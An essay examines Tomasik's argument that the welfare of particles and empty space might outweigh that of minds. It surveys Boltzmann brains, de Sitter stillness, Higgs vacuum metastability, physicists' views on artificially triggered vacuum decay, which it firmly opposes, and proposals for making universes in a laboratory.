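If physical events do have welfare, the simplest guess is that attraction is pleasant and repulsion unpleasant. Tomasik expects processes that resemble seeking and those that resemble avoidance to be roughly balanced, at least before anyone looks closely. He therefore thinks it about equally likely that a typical person would judge the total to be good or bad.

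He isn't sure that the two kinds of force differ morally, though. Perhaps any net force means a particle is dissatisfied with its present state. Some Buddhists would count both seeking and avoiding as suffering, because both are forms of striving. Schopenhauer thought of gravity and electricity as forces of the will, an endless desire that causes suffering. Barry Kort, a reader of Tomasik's essay, applied the idea to transistors. Manufacturers add impurities to silicon so that it has more electrons than low-energy places for them to rest, which leaves the surplus "homeless".

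This would make physics bad almost everywhere. But even people can strive without suffering. A hungry woman walking to a good dinner is striving, and she may be enjoying the walk. We can ask her whether she is. Roelofs and Kuske observe that for particles, a balance of forces could be either blissful contentment or torturous frustration. Tomasik replied to Arvan's April Fools' post that matter might prefer to spread out and calm down, and we couldn't tell from anything matter does which of them is right.

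Gottlieb and Fischer argue that if eels kept away from other eels, their evolution and physiology would support the idea that they find closeness unpleasant. Electrons have no evolution or physiology to provide such evidence. Even destroying an electron has unclear effects on its welfare. When an electron meets its antiparticle, a positron, both disappear and leave two photons. This spares the electron if its future would have been bad and deprives it if its future would have been good, but we have no idea which it would have been.

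Tomasik objects to assuming that happiness and suffering in physics balance out just because we don't know which is greater. Further thought might reveal a reason to expect more of one than the other, and a person may stop looking because she doesn't want to spend her life helping atoms. He also notes that an exact balance wouldn't be neutral for everyone. If physics contains one unit of happiness for every unit of suffering, and someone counts suffering twice as heavily, each such pair is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to her. This result reflects her values and still depends on the guess that the amounts are equal.

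### A fact or an attitude

Tomasik considers panpsychism an attitude, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as a matter of fact. He thinks that once we have described everything an electron does, all that remains is to choose how broadly to use the word "conscious" and how much to care. He sees a water droplet as a collection of molecules that, like him, is influenced by its surroundings and responds to them. He says that this makes him feel a tiny amount of empathy for it, and that he isn't reluctantly following an argument.

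If panpsychism is a matter of fact, the question of whether an electron suffers has a true answer, even if nobody ever finds it. A person can also be unsure about panpsychism and give it a probability. Vinding's evidence about genes and brains should lower that probability, but it's hard to see how it could reach exactly zero, so Tomasik's multiplication still applies.

If panpsychism is an attitude, there is no hidden fact to discover. Someone may feel differently about electrons after learning from biology how little they resemble suffering animals. But if she learns everything about electrons and still doesn't care about them, she hasn't made a mistake. She can give them a weight of exactly zero without claiming to be certain of anything, and the total will stay zero however many years of vacuum she counts. She also can't simply assign the attitude a small probability and multiply by the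 welfare at stake, because uncertainty about values runs into the two-envelopes problem, in which the answer depends on whose welfare serves as the unit.

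## Does empty space stay active forever?

Tomasik's ratio holds only if empty space stays active for as long as it lasts. The usual argument that it will starts with dark energy.

Imagine a box with four particles in each cubic metre. If the box doubles in volume and nobody adds particles, only two remain in each cubic metre. Dark energy in its simplest form, a cosmological constant, doesn't thin out like this. As Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, explains, its density stays the same however much space grows. So matter and light dwindle towards nothing, and eventually the cosmological constant (written Λ) alone sets the rate of expansion:

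H = √(Λ/3)

The units here and below are chosen so that the speed of light and similar constants equal 1. Because Λ never changes, H doesn't either, which is why constant dark energy leads to de Sitter space.

An observer there would have a horizon about ten billion light-years away. Space beyond it recedes so fast that light from there never arrives. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking showed that the horizon of a black hole gives off heat, and he and Gary Gibbons soon found that a de Sitter horizon does too. A particle detector in empty de Sitter space would register radiation with a temperature of

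T = H/2π

Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, puts this temperature at about 10^-33 electronvolts, or roughly 10^-29 of a degree above absolute zero, and it never falls any lower.

### How a brain could form in empty space

A gas at a steady temperature keeps fluctuating. Its molecules usually spread out evenly, but they can all drift into one corner, and given enough time they will. Physicists describe this with entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements look the same from outside. The chance that entropy spontaneously falls by an amount ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so small falls are common and large ones are extremely rare.

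In the 1890s Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that our part of the universe might be one of these rare falls in entropy. Arthur Eddington pointed out the flaw in 1931, which is that a fluctuation just large enough to contain a mathematical physicist is far more likely than one large enough to contain a galaxy. Later physicists took this argument to its limit, where the most common observer is a lone brain with nothing around it.

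Carroll estimates how long such a brain would take to appear. He treats the vacuum as a very cold gas in which each particle has an energy of about T. Making an object of mass M uses up M/T of these particles, so the entropy falls by about M/T. A minimal brain might need 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, which have about 6 × 10^32 electronvolts of energy between them. Therefore

ΔS ≈ (6 × 10^32) ÷ 10^-33 ≈ 10^66

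and the wait is roughly 10^(10^66) years. That is far longer than the 10^(10^50) years given on Reducing Suffering, but either wait is negligible beside the lifetime Tomasik gives the vacuum, so the brains would still vastly outnumber ordinary minds. Carroll's generous upper limit on the number of ordinary observers in a region the size of the observable universe is 10^124.

So changing physics could take priority even for someone who values only human-like experience. That experience would be strange, though. Carroll expects a Boltzmann brain to form slowly, in roughly the reverse of the way it later falls apart, and there is no reason to expect its memories to be accurate.

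### The argument that the vacuum is still

Carroll (2013), in *The Higgs Boson vs. Boltzmann Brains*, still accepted that eternal de Sitter space would produce these brains. He and Kimberly Boddy hoped that the vacuum would decay naturally before many could form. A year later they and Jason Pollack argued that there might be nothing to escape from. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, begin with the loose way in which physicists use the phrase "quantum fluctuation". It can refer to any of these:

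- **Vacuum fluctuations** are a spread in the results that a measurement could give. An electron in an atom has no exact position, so measurements would find it in different places, but nothing has to be moving about in the meantime.
- **Measurement-induced fluctuations** are the varying results that a device records when it measures the same kind of state again and again.
- **Boltzmann fluctuations** are real changes in a system's microscopic state, like the gas drifting into a corner.

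A brain needs a Boltzmann fluctuation. Vacuum fluctuations can't assemble anything, because they aren't processes.

Over a time t, a quantum state with a definite energy E changes only by a factor of e^(−iEt). This factor multiplies the whole state and has no observable effect, so physicists call the state stationary. A thermal mixture of stationary states is stationary too. Unlike a gas in a box, whose molecules keep moving even when its temperature is steady, a stationary quantum state has no underlying motion.

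Boddy and colleagues argue that the de Sitter vacuum is stationary in this sense. Its temperature describes what a detector would register, but empty space has no detectors. A detector has to start in a blank "ready" state, far from equilibrium with its surroundings, and one left behind by a civilisation would eventually reach equilibrium with the vacuum and stop recording.

Boddy and colleagues also need to show that our universe ends up in this state. They rely on the cosmic no-hair theorem. Expansion stretches any disturbance and carries it over the horizon, and the traces that remain inside fade exponentially. For sufficiently heavy fields, the traces shrink by a factor of about 2.7 roughly every ten billion years. A few Boltzmann brains might form while this happens, but their total would be finite and presumably small. The proof doesn't cover gravity. Boddy and colleagues use a simpler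 field as a stand-in and expect gravity to behave the same way.

If they are right, Tomasik's argument has a problem that doesn't depend on the far future, because the vacuum between two galaxies is already as uneventful as it will ever be. Tomasik says in a footnote that he isn't completely sure whether their proposal eliminates virtual particles, whose coming and going sounds like a long series of events. The proposal keeps the measurable effects that physicists attribute to these particles, such as the Casimir effect, a slight force between uncharged metal plates, but it denies that the effects involve anything happening over time.

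### Finite or infinite?

The answer depends on how many different states the universe could be in. A drop of ink spreads out in a sealed glass of water, but because its molecules have limited room, after an immense time they will happen to gather into a drop again. In an endless ocean, they might never do so. Similarly, Boddy and colleagues argue that a disturbance in de Sitter space can disappear for good if the space of possible states is infinite. If it is finite, the disturbance eventually returns. The leftover fluctuations have a typical size of about 1/√d, where d is the number of independent states available to the surroundings, so they vanish completely only when d is infinite.

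There is a serious case that the number of possible states is finite. A de Sitter horizon has an entropy proportional to its area, about 10^122 for ours. If that entropy counts possible states, there are about e^(10^122) of them. Some physicists also hold that the horizon and the region inside it form a complete system, which nothing ever leaves. If so, a version of Poincaré's recurrence theorem applies, and the region must eventually come back arbitrarily close to any state it has been in, including those that contained the brains.

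The case for an infinite number comes from ordinary quantum field theory, which always has infinitely many states. Even if the region inside one horizon has only finitely many, the full theory would have infinitely many if it also allowed a vacuum with exactly zero energy. Some versions of string theory do. *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015) repeats the condition plainly: the worry goes away "as long as the underlying Hilbert space is infinite-dimensional". (Hilbert space is the mathematical space of possible quantum states.)

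Recurrence would also change Tomasik's calculation. Carroll puts the recurrence time at roughly 10^(10^122) years, vastly shorter than Tomasik's 10^(10^(10^56)) years. Our region would therefore return close to its present state, new minds included, long before Tomasik's period ended, and the empty time for each era of minds would be about 10^(10^122) years. This removes one level of exponents from his ratio but doesn't change his conclusion, because 10^200 is still negligible by comparison.

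The stillness argument also assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which telescopes can't test. In this interpretation, the quantum state never collapses, and all the possible outcomes of a measurement occur in separate branches. In the rival theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles also have definite positions, which might keep changing while the quantum state stays the same, although later work argues that in practice they wouldn't produce brains. Boddy and colleagues would expect real fluctuations in theories where quantum states collapse at random. They call this a rare case in which a physicist's preferred interpretation can drastically change what she expects to observe.

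Even within many-worlds, the argument depends on what counts as something happening. Carroll reports an objection, based on work by Seth Lloyd, that a stationary state can be described as a set of alternative histories that don't interfere with each other, many of which are full of activity. If an event happens whenever it is part of such a history, Boltzmann brains are inevitable in almost any universe. Carroll finds this very different from the usual picture, but he counts it among the loopholes that need more study.

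Work from 2026 hasn't settled the question. *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* (A, Banks and Fischler, 2026) describes a model with a finite number of states and no recurrences. Poincaré's theorem doesn't apply to the model because it requires the same law of change to operate at all times, and part of the model's law varies at random. The system need not return to an earlier state, but it keeps fluctuating. However, each de Sitter universe in the model sits inside a black hole in a larger universe and merges with its surroundings long before a recurrence could occur. Nobody inside could know in advance when the merger will happen.

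The same paper argues that no experiment could ever observe a recurrence, because no detector would survive long enough. Even the largest known superclusters of galaxies should collapse within 10^20 to 10^30 years. This may be a good reason for physicists to lose interest in recurrences, but it isn't a moral reason to ignore them, because pain hurts even if nobody can detect it.

In *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, Nomura and Ugajin (2026) want to extract predictions from a theory of a closed universe. On the standard reasoning, that theory makes an empty universe like our future one about e^(10^120) times likelier than the starting state they need. Boltzmann brains would then far outnumber ordinary observers, so they list the absence of such brains as a requirement for the underlying theory. But they also expect the number of relevant states to be finite, and Boddy and colleagues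 expect the brains to return in that case. Nomura and Ugajin give reasons to think that a vacuum's heat needn't produce observers, but they don't prove it.

### Theories that undermine themselves

Like other physicists, Nomura and Ugajin treat Boltzmann brains as something a good theory must avoid. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) already describes a test that a theory fails if freak observers vastly outnumber normal ones. The common justification is that if nearly all observers were Boltzmann brains, each of us would probably be one, and we aren't.

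Carroll rejects this justification, using an example from James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. Suppose biologists work out that there is a 50 per cent chance of life on Jupiter, and that any such life would include a trillion intelligent Jovians. A human who assumes she is a typical mind in the solar system must conclude that the chance of Jovians is below 1 per cent. She would have learned this without looking at Jupiter, which can't be right.

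Carroll's own objection is better. If the universe is full of random fluctuations, then most observers with exactly your memories and surroundings are fluctuations too. Checking doesn't help, because most observers who remember checking are also fluctuations. But then your knowledge of physics most likely arose by chance, and so did your reasons for believing in a universe full of fluctuations. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable because they "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed". He recommends giving them a prior probability of zero, or very close to it.

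Tomasik originally drew a similar lesson. He wrote that the vast number of Boltzmann brains suggests his picture of physics is wrong, and that nobody can draw solid conclusions from that picture. In 2015 he added that he now prefers anthropic decision theory, which concerns what an agent should do rather than which observer she probably is. On this theory, a huge number of brains elsewhere is not evidence against his picture of physics.

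That deals with the argument from typicality, but Carroll had already abandoned that argument. Anthropic decision theory may also help us decide how to act, since a Boltzmann brain falls apart before its decisions matter and we may as well choose as ordinary people would. But Tomasik also needs an estimate of how long the vacuum fluctuates, and that estimate comes from physics we would have no reason to trust if the estimate were right.

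Carroll's recommendation also leaves open whether the probability should be zero or "very close to zero". The difference doesn't matter to a cosmologist choosing between models, but it does to someone who multiplies that probability by 10^(10^(10^56)).

Even if Boltzmann brains are ruled out, empty space could still produce particles. An electron and a positron together have about 10^6 electronvolts of energy, so by Carroll's formula the entropy falls by only about 10^39 when a pair appears. A vacuum that lasted 10^(10^50) years could therefore produce a great many electrons and practically no brains. It would outlast minds by a factor of 10^(10^50 − 200) without giving anyone a reason to distrust their memories. This scenario is possible but looks contrived, because something would have to end the vacuum before brains became common. Slow vacuum decay wouldn't be enough, because the space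 between the decayed regions keeps growing and leaves room for brains.

### Could an unchanging state have welfare?

Tomasik asks whether the vacuum would matter less morally, or not at all, if it became perfectly still, and he leaves the question open. His own reasons for caring about physics suggest that it would not matter at all, because they rest largely on how particles respond to each other, and nothing in a stationary state responds to anything.

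According to Russellian panpsychism, an electron needn't do anything to have experiences, so perhaps a still vacuum could also have some constant experience. The case that such an experience would be good or bad is weak even for electrons, and weaker for a vacuum that may contain no electrons.

Counting the years also raises a problem. We think an hour of pain is worse than a minute of it, but during that hour the person's brain keeps changing, and a clock could time the pain. In a universe where nothing changes, no clock runs. Physicists can still write down a time t, but it affects only the factor e^(−iEt), which can't be observed. It isn't obvious that such a state has more welfare if t is larger, so we might be counting one state 10^(10^(10^56)) times.

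Boddy and colleagues mention that one can find time inside an unchanging state by treating part of it as a clock and asking how the rest correlates with the clock's readings. On this approach, a large number of Boltzmann brains exist at every moment in space that seems perfectly still. The approach would also apply to flat empty space, which has no temperature. Davenport and Olum (2010), in *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?*, regard brains that arise as quantum fluctuations in the vacuum as an even worse problem than thermal ones. Anyone who counts these brains should conclude that space can seem still without being free of them. But she would also have to accept that the space in front of her is full of minds now, and Carroll's worry about trusting one's own reasoning would return in full, even without arguments that assume we are typical observers.

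### What the measurements suggest

All of this assumes that dark energy is constant, but hints that it isn't have grown stronger since 2025. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies to trace how fast the universe has expanded. In March 2025, its team combined this map with observations of supernovae and the afterglow of the big bang. Weakening dark energy fitted the combined data better than constant dark energy, by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations depending on the supernova catalogue. Physicists usually want 5 to claim a discovery. The Dark Energy Survey later recalibrated the supernovae behind the highest figure, lowering it to 3.2.

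Some physicists remain unconvinced in 2026. A and colleagues write that the evidence still seems to point to a de Sitter future "despite some recent claims", and Janssen says that modern data strongly suggest endless expansion. Neither paper includes a new analysis of the data, and Janssen's began as a talk in 2024, so they reflect some theorists' views more than recent changes in the evidence.

If dark energy is weakening, it could level off at a lower positive value, which would lead to a colder de Sitter space, or it could fall away and leave a negative cosmological constant, which would pull everything back together. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) explore the second possibility in *The Lifespan of our Universe*. The best-fitting version of their model gives a total lifespan of about 33 billion years from the big bang, with a little under 20 billion remaining. Other versions fit the data nearly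 as well, so the figure is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

In a collapsing universe, minds and matter would have similar amounts of time, so the comparison would again be between atoms and people. In an endless universe that becomes still, activity would end at about the time the last matter and black holes disappear, after 10^200 years at most. Tomasik generously assumes that minds would last just as long, but if they die out with the stars, after about 10^14 years, active physics would last up to 10^186 times longer. Giving physics a small enough moral weight could still cancel that advantage.

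| Cosmic future | What happens to empty space | Years of active physics compared with years of minds |
|---|---|---|
| Endless and active | It fluctuates forever, perhaps with recurrences | About 10^(10^(10^56)) to 10^200 on Tomasik's figures, or 10^(10^122) to 10^200 with Carroll's recurrence time. Almost any moral weight above zero puts physics first. |
| Endless and still | It settles into a stationary state | Between about equal and 10^186 to 1, if stillness has no welfare. The size of the moral weight matters again. |
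| Collapse | No lasting empty stage occurs | Roughly equal, with tens of billions of years for each. An atom needs more than about 10^-70 of a person's importance for atoms to come first. |

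## Which lasting changes to physics are conceivable?

Permanently changing how empty space behaves would take more than control over matter. Moving atoms or stars doesn't change the laws of physics, and the new arrangement lasts no longer than the matter does. Two proposals go further. A civilisation might shift our vacuum into a different state, or it might create new universes in a laboratory, which would add to what exists without changing the physics of our own universe.

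### How a vacuum decays

Physicists describe the world with fields, which have a value at every point in space. The vacuum is the combination of values that the fields settle into when no particles are present. One field, the Higgs field, gives electrons and many other particles their masses. If it settled at a different value, those masses would change and ordinary chemistry would stop.

*Vacuum Decay*, a forum post about a survey of physicists, compares our situation to that of a ball resting in a dip on a hillside. Small pushes don't dislodge the ball, but there is lower ground further down. Physicists call a vacuum like this metastable. For the Higgs field, the energy of a value h is roughly

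V(h) = −½μ²h² + ¼λh⁴

Here μ and λ are numbers that have to be measured. When h is small, the first term dominates and the energy falls as h grows. At larger h the second term dominates and the energy rises, which leaves a dip where our vacuum sits. But λ isn't constant, because other particles contribute to it and its effective value depends on h. If λ becomes negative at very large h, the energy starts to fall again and eventually drops below its value in our vacuum.

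The field can reach that lower ground without enough energy to climb the hill, because quantum mechanics allows it to tunnel through. This happens first in one tiny region, as a bubble of the new vacuum. The bubble releases energy throughout its volume but has to pay for its wall. If its radius is R, its total energy is

E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

where σ is the energy cost of each unit of wall and ε is the energy released by each unit of volume. In a small bubble the cost of the wall dominates, and the bubble shrinks away. Once R exceeds 2σ/ε, growing releases more energy than it costs, and the bubble keeps growing. Tunnelling can't create energy, so the bubble has to start with E = 0, which gives it a radius of 3σ/ε, already past the point of no return. (The formula treats the wall as thin. That is a poor approximation for the Higgs field, but the same competition decides the outcome.)

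If the starting radius is R₀, then after a time t the radius is given by

R² = R₀² + c²t²

where c is the speed of light. One commenter on the forum post rightly points out that the wall has mass and must travel slower than light. However, R₀ would be far smaller than a proton, so the wall gets extremely close to light speed almost at once. Light that left the edge of the bubble at the start would reach Earth ahead of the wall by only about the time light takes to cross R₀. Nobody would have any warning.

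### Near the border of stability

Whether λ becomes negative depends mainly on the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark. A heavier Higgs boson means that λ starts higher, and a heavier top quark makes it fall faster. The Higgs boson's mass is about 125 GeV and the top quark's is about 172.5 GeV, where 1 GeV is slightly more than the mass of a proton.

With these masses, λ reaches zero at around 10^10 GeV, according to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (Baer and Barger, 2026). That is nearly a million times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, so the claim that our vacuum is metastable assumes that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, still works at energies nobody has tested.

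Even if the Standard Model does hold that far, the verdict is close. Baer and Barger report that the vacuum is completely stable if the top quark's mass is below 171.53 GeV, give or take 0.42. They compare this limit with three estimates:

- An average of several measurements gives 172.1 ± 0.6 GeV, less than one standard deviation above the limit.
- A measurement by the CMS experiment gives 170.5 ± 0.8 GeV, which is below the limit, although a more complete calculation might raise it by about 1 GeV.
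- A recent fit to many kinds of data gives 172.81 ± 0.26 GeV, about 2.6 standard deviations above the limit.

These estimates use the top quark's pole mass, which is defined within the theory. In the most precise measurements, experimenters reconstruct the top quark from its decay products and find the mass setting that makes a computer simulation fit the result. This setting differs from the pole mass by 0.6 to 0.9 GeV, about the same as the difference in top quark mass that separates a stable vacuum from a metastable one.

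A single undiscovered particle could also determine whether the vacuum is stable. In *Constraining the real singlet extension of the SM*, Bosse, Hiller and colleagues (2026) add to the Standard Model a particle that interacts with ordinary matter only through the Higgs field. Its main effect on λ is proportional to the square of its coupling to the Higgs field, so it raises λ whether the coupling is positive or negative. In their example, a coupling of 0.2 moves the border of stability close to the measured values, and a coupling of 0.6 makes the vacuum stable with a margin of five standard deviations. An upgraded Large Hadron Collider should be able to test many of these cases.

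Other new particles would make the vacuum less stable. In *Higgs Criticality and the Metastability Bound*, Detering, Enguita and colleagues (2025) explore models in which the instability appears at around 1,000 GeV instead of 10^10 GeV. They hope this would explain why the Higgs boson is so light. So although Standard Model calculations favour a metastable vacuum, they are weak evidence about energies where many physicists expect the model to fail.

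### How long our vacuum would last

In an endless universe a bubble will eventually form somewhere, so "the lifetime of the vacuum" needs a definition. *A new connection between WIMP dark matter and the hierarchy problem* (2025) takes it to be the time by which a bubble has probably formed in a given observer's past light cone, the set of places and times from which light could have reached her. In de Sitter space, each additional year adds about one horizon's worth of space to this set. The lifetime is therefore

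τ ≈ 3H³ / 4πΓ

where H is the expansion rate and Γ is the number of bubbles that form per unit of volume and time.

The vacuum decay rate Γ depends mostly on a factor e^(−S), with S = 8π²/(3|λ|), where λ is the Higgs self-coupling. *Gauge Field Fluctuations Protect the Higgs Vacuum When a Small Universe Begins* (Zhang, 2026) gives S as about 2,600 when λ is −0.01, which is close to its value at very high energies according to current measurements. The factor is then about 10^-1,140. Because the bubbles are so small and would form so fast, there are something like 10^220 opportunities a year for one to form inside our horizon. The resulting lifetime is about 10^920 years.

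That calculation leaves out several corrections, but the uncertain mass of the top quark matters more. Zhang finds that each extra GeV of top quark mass lowers λ by about 0.0066. The lifetime falls to about 10^560 years if the top quark is 0.7 GeV heavier than assumed, and rises to about 10^1,900 years if it is 0.7 GeV lighter. *Sensitivity of Standard Model Vacuum Stability to Enhanced Scalar Couplings* (2025) quotes a decay rate of about 10^-600 a year, which corresponds to a lifetime within this range, although it doesn't make clear what volume the rate applies to.

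Detering and colleagues mention a much shorter time of 10^130 years, which comes from a hypothesis about a multiverse with many kinds of vacuum. Under this hypothesis, an observer who survived repeated decays would tend to find herself in vacua that last about that long. The figure is not an estimate of how long our own vacuum will last.

All of these times are much longer than the age of the universe, which is about 10^10 years. Our vacuum's survival until now would be surprising only if the top quark were heavier than about 177.7 GeV.

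### What decay does to endless activity

A lifetime of 10^920 years is far longer than the 10^200 years that Tomasik allows for minds, but it is negligible next to his 10^(10^(10^56)) years of active vacuum. For someone who follows a single region of space, the ratio of active vacuum to minds falls to

10^920 ÷ 10^200 = 10^720

This is still enormous, but a small enough moral weight could now offset it. Someone who gives a year of vacuum less than 10^-720 of the moral weight of a year of civilisation would put minds first. So would the sceptic who gave a pair of virtual particles a probability of only 10^(−10^(10^55)) of being conscious. Boltzmann brains would also add almost nothing to the calculation, because Carroll's estimate of the wait for one is 10^(10^66) years and the region would almost certainly have decayed by then.

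But across all of space, undecayed vacuum never runs out. The volume of empty space will eventually double about every 4 billion years, so decay would have to destroy half of the remaining space in that time to keep up. On the estimate above, destroying half would take around 10^920 years. Each bubble of decayed vacuum grows at nearly the speed of light, but the space between distant bubbles grows faster, so the bubbles never fill the universe and the amount of undecayed vacuum increases forever.

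The right count depends on whether a horizon and the region inside it form a complete system. If they do, there may be no additional space outside to count, and natural decay would really end the activity. On the more familiar view, the space beyond our horizon is as real as the space inside it, so Tomasik's number still holds.

Detering and colleagues expect the lower-energy vacuum inside a bubble to have negative energy, which would make the interior collapse under its own gravity. If so, vacuum decay would end whatever was happening in a region, rather than give it new laws under which things could go better for the next 10^920 years. Someone who thinks physics contains more suffering than happiness might still welcome this, but couldn't describe it as improving the lives of particles.

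If the new vacuum had positive energy instead, the bubble would become another de Sitter space with its own horizon and temperature. The earlier questions about whether empty space stays active would apply to it too.

### Can anyone trigger it?

Waiting for natural decay achieves nothing, so the case for changing physics this way depends on whether a civilisation could start a bubble on purpose. It would have to squeeze enough energy into a small enough region, or push the fields into the right configuration by some other means. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked physicists whether this is possible. Of the 105 researchers they approached, 20 replied, and 85 per cent of those had published on vacuum decay.

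Respondents put the probability that our vacuum is metastable at 45.6 per cent on average, but their answers fell into three groups. Seven answered between 70 and 95 per cent, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven answered between 0 and 10 per cent, mostly because they expect the Standard Model to be wrong at such high energies. Six answered 50 per cent, and many of them said that no firm number was possible. The groups disagree more about what to conclude from the Standard Model calculation, which nobody fully trusts, than about the calculation itself.

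Respondents then had to suppose that the vacuum is metastable and say how likely it is that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably trigger its decay. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 per cent. This can't be right if their breakdown of the answers is. Eleven people answered zero, five answered between 90 and 100, one answered 10 and one answered 50. Even if the other two, whose answers they don't describe, also said zero, the average is at least

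(5 × 90 + 10 + 50) ÷ 20 = 25.5 per cent

The forum version gives the same average and breakdown, so it doesn't resolve the conflict. The average is probably wrong, because 20 answers between 0 and 100 with an average of 18.8 can't have the reported standard deviation of 42. If the five high answers averaged 95 and the two missing ones were zero, the average would be about 27 per cent and the standard deviation about 42. The forum version also gives an average of 36.3 per cent for respondents who had published on vacuum decay and rated themselves highly, but that figure may need checking too.

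Neither average describes what the physicists think, since nearly all of them were close to one end of the scale or the other. Those who answered zero gave three main reasons:

- **It would have happened already.** The early universe was extremely hot and dense, and in the 13.7 billion years since then nature has probably carried out every experiment that we could (four respondents).
- **The energy is out of reach.** The required energy is too high, or quantum field theory doesn't allow the process (three respondents).
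- **Experiments are local.** An experiment affects only its surroundings and not the Higgs vacuum as a whole (two respondents).

The claim that experiments are local seems the weakest. If the vacuum is metastable, natural vacuum decay would also start in one tiny place, and a large enough bubble would spread by itself.

The argument from history is better, but it counts mainly against crude methods, because violent natural events are rarely well organised. Physicists have used carefully arranged lasers and magnets to cool atoms to billionths of a degree above absolute zero, far colder than any natural place we know of. Starting a bubble might similarly need a precise arrangement that no exploding star ever produces. We also couldn't have observed the vacuum around us decaying, because nobody would be here if it had. In one model of how the universe began, Zhang estimates that the vacuum had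 about a 70 per cent chance of surviving. If that model is right, we can infer little from our survival about what careful engineering could do.

The five respondents who answered 90 per cent or more argued that a sufficiently motivated civilisation with arbitrarily advanced technology can do anything that the laws of physics permit. Respondents suggested particle accelerators as wide as the sun, accelerators that reach the Planck scale (an energy of about 10^19 GeV, where gravity becomes important for particles), and artificial black holes. But the argument relies on the assumption of arbitrarily advanced technology, and the laws of physics permit many things that no civilisation could build with the matter available to it. Even respondents who thought decay was possible generally expected that a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy would find it very hard to trigger.

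The sample is small, and it may lean towards low answers. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared that journalists would use the results to attack current experiments. Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear unconsciously influenced some who did reply. (They stress that the survey has no bearing on the safety of any existing or planned collider, and natural collisions far more violent than those at colliders have done no harm.)

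Triggered decay seems to be an open possibility, though nobody can estimate its probability well. That is enough for Tomasik's multiplication, but it falls well short of showing that a civilisation could change physics if it wanted to.

### Why most people would reject it

Deliberate vacuum decay would kill every person and animal in the bubble's path and destroy everything they had made or hoped to do. No one would survive to benefit, and a mistake could not be reversed. Anyone who cares about happiness, freedom, knowledge, nature or their family's survival has a decisive reason to oppose it. The bubble might also reach other civilisations, whose members would have had no say in the decision and might have lives well worth living.

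Most moral views also forbid killing people who haven't agreed to die, even if it would greatly benefit others. Here the supposed beneficiaries are electrons or patches of vacuum, which may have no welfare. Even someone confident that they have welfare can't tell whether it is good or bad on balance, so she might be destroying happiness.

Tomasik doesn't propose vacuum decay as the solution, and the civilisation he pictures would wait until minds had little left to lose. Waiting would answer part of the objection, but it wouldn't protect younger civilisations elsewhere. The longer the civilisation waited, the less of the universe the bubble could reach, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

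The half-joking forum post about Boltzmann brains proposes triggering vacuum decay, although its author isn't sure how much of the post to endorse. The author wants humanity to invent "reverse dark energy" first, because a bubble of decay couldn't reach distant galaxies. A reader objected that the post assumes these brains suffer more than they enjoy. Evolution may have made human pain stronger than human pleasure because mistakes could be fatal, but brains that form at random did not evolve. The reader guessed that their pleasure and pain would be about equal, and concluded that we have no idea what net effect preventing these brains would have.

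The author agreed that this was a good point, but still leaned towards suffering. Perhaps existing for only a fraction of a second is distressing, or perhaps pleasure needs a more finely tuned structure than pain does, but these are guesses. A fluctuation that copied a human brain would also copy its capacity for pain, whereas a random mind of another kind might have no feelings we would recognise. Destroying a universe because of either guess would be very reckless.

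One commenter on the survey post argued that decay is less bad if the many-worlds interpretation is true, because a chance decay destroys only one branch of reality and we will only ever experience the branches where it didn't happen. Another replied that, by the same reasoning, you should be happy to enter a machine that flips a coin and shoots you if it lands on tails. That reply seems right, because people care about what happens to others and about what happens after their own deaths. The many-worlds argument also does little to make deliberate decay seem less bad, since a reliable method of causing it would work in nearly every branch.

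The forum version of the survey mentions that a civilisation might also trigger decay by accident, or threaten to trigger it to gain power over its rivals. So someone who gives no weight to physics still has a reason to care whether decay is possible, because one reckless group could end everything else.

### Universes in a laboratory

Creating a universe in a laboratory would add to what exists without destroying what is already here. *How to create a universe* defines this as an intelligent species deliberately making a physical universe with the artificial means available to it.

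The idea depends on inflation, the early universe's burst of expansion. Like dark energy, inflating material doesn't thin out as it expands, so its total energy grows with its volume. Gravity's negative energy offsets this growth. A tiny amount could therefore grow as large as the observable universe. Andrei Linde, one of the founders of inflationary cosmology, has written that a milligram might be enough, and that it would produce infinitely many universes because inflation would keep restarting in parts of it.

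The original plan, from the late 1980s, was to make a bubble of false vacuum, here meaning a region with more energy than the space around it. Unlike the lower-energy bubble in vacuum decay, it wouldn't swallow our universe. From outside, it would look like a small black hole. Its interior would expand into newly created space, joined to ours by a narrow throat that would soon close.

In 1987, Edward Farhi and Alan Guth found an obstacle to creating a universe in the laboratory. *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?* summarises their result as showing that a bubble large enough to inflate must begin with a singularity, a point where density becomes infinite and the known laws of physics stop working. Our own universe may have begun with a singularity, but nobody knows how to make one.

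Farhi and Guth suggested that quantum tunnelling might avoid the need for a singularity. An engineer would make a small bubble, which doesn't require one, and the bubble would then tunnel to a size at which it could inflate. But a small bubble collapses as soon as it forms, which leaves almost no time for such an unlikely event.

In 2006 Nobuyuki Sakai and colleagues proposed starting with a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a north pole or a south pole but not both. Some theories predict stable monopoles that already have false vacuum at their centre, so the seed wouldn't collapse. An engineer could add mass to one by firing other particles at it until it began to inflate. An earlier paper, *Creation and Structure of Baby Universes in Monopole Collisions*, proposed colliding several monopoles to form a larger one. In one version of that scenario a singularity appears anyway,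 and in both versions the later history of the new universe is unpredictable.

Nobody has found a monopole, and making one would take far more energy than any existing accelerator can supply. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering collects physicists' opinions of the idea. Alexander Vilenkin says it is possible in principle, and Guth says it is "all up in the air" and far from practical.

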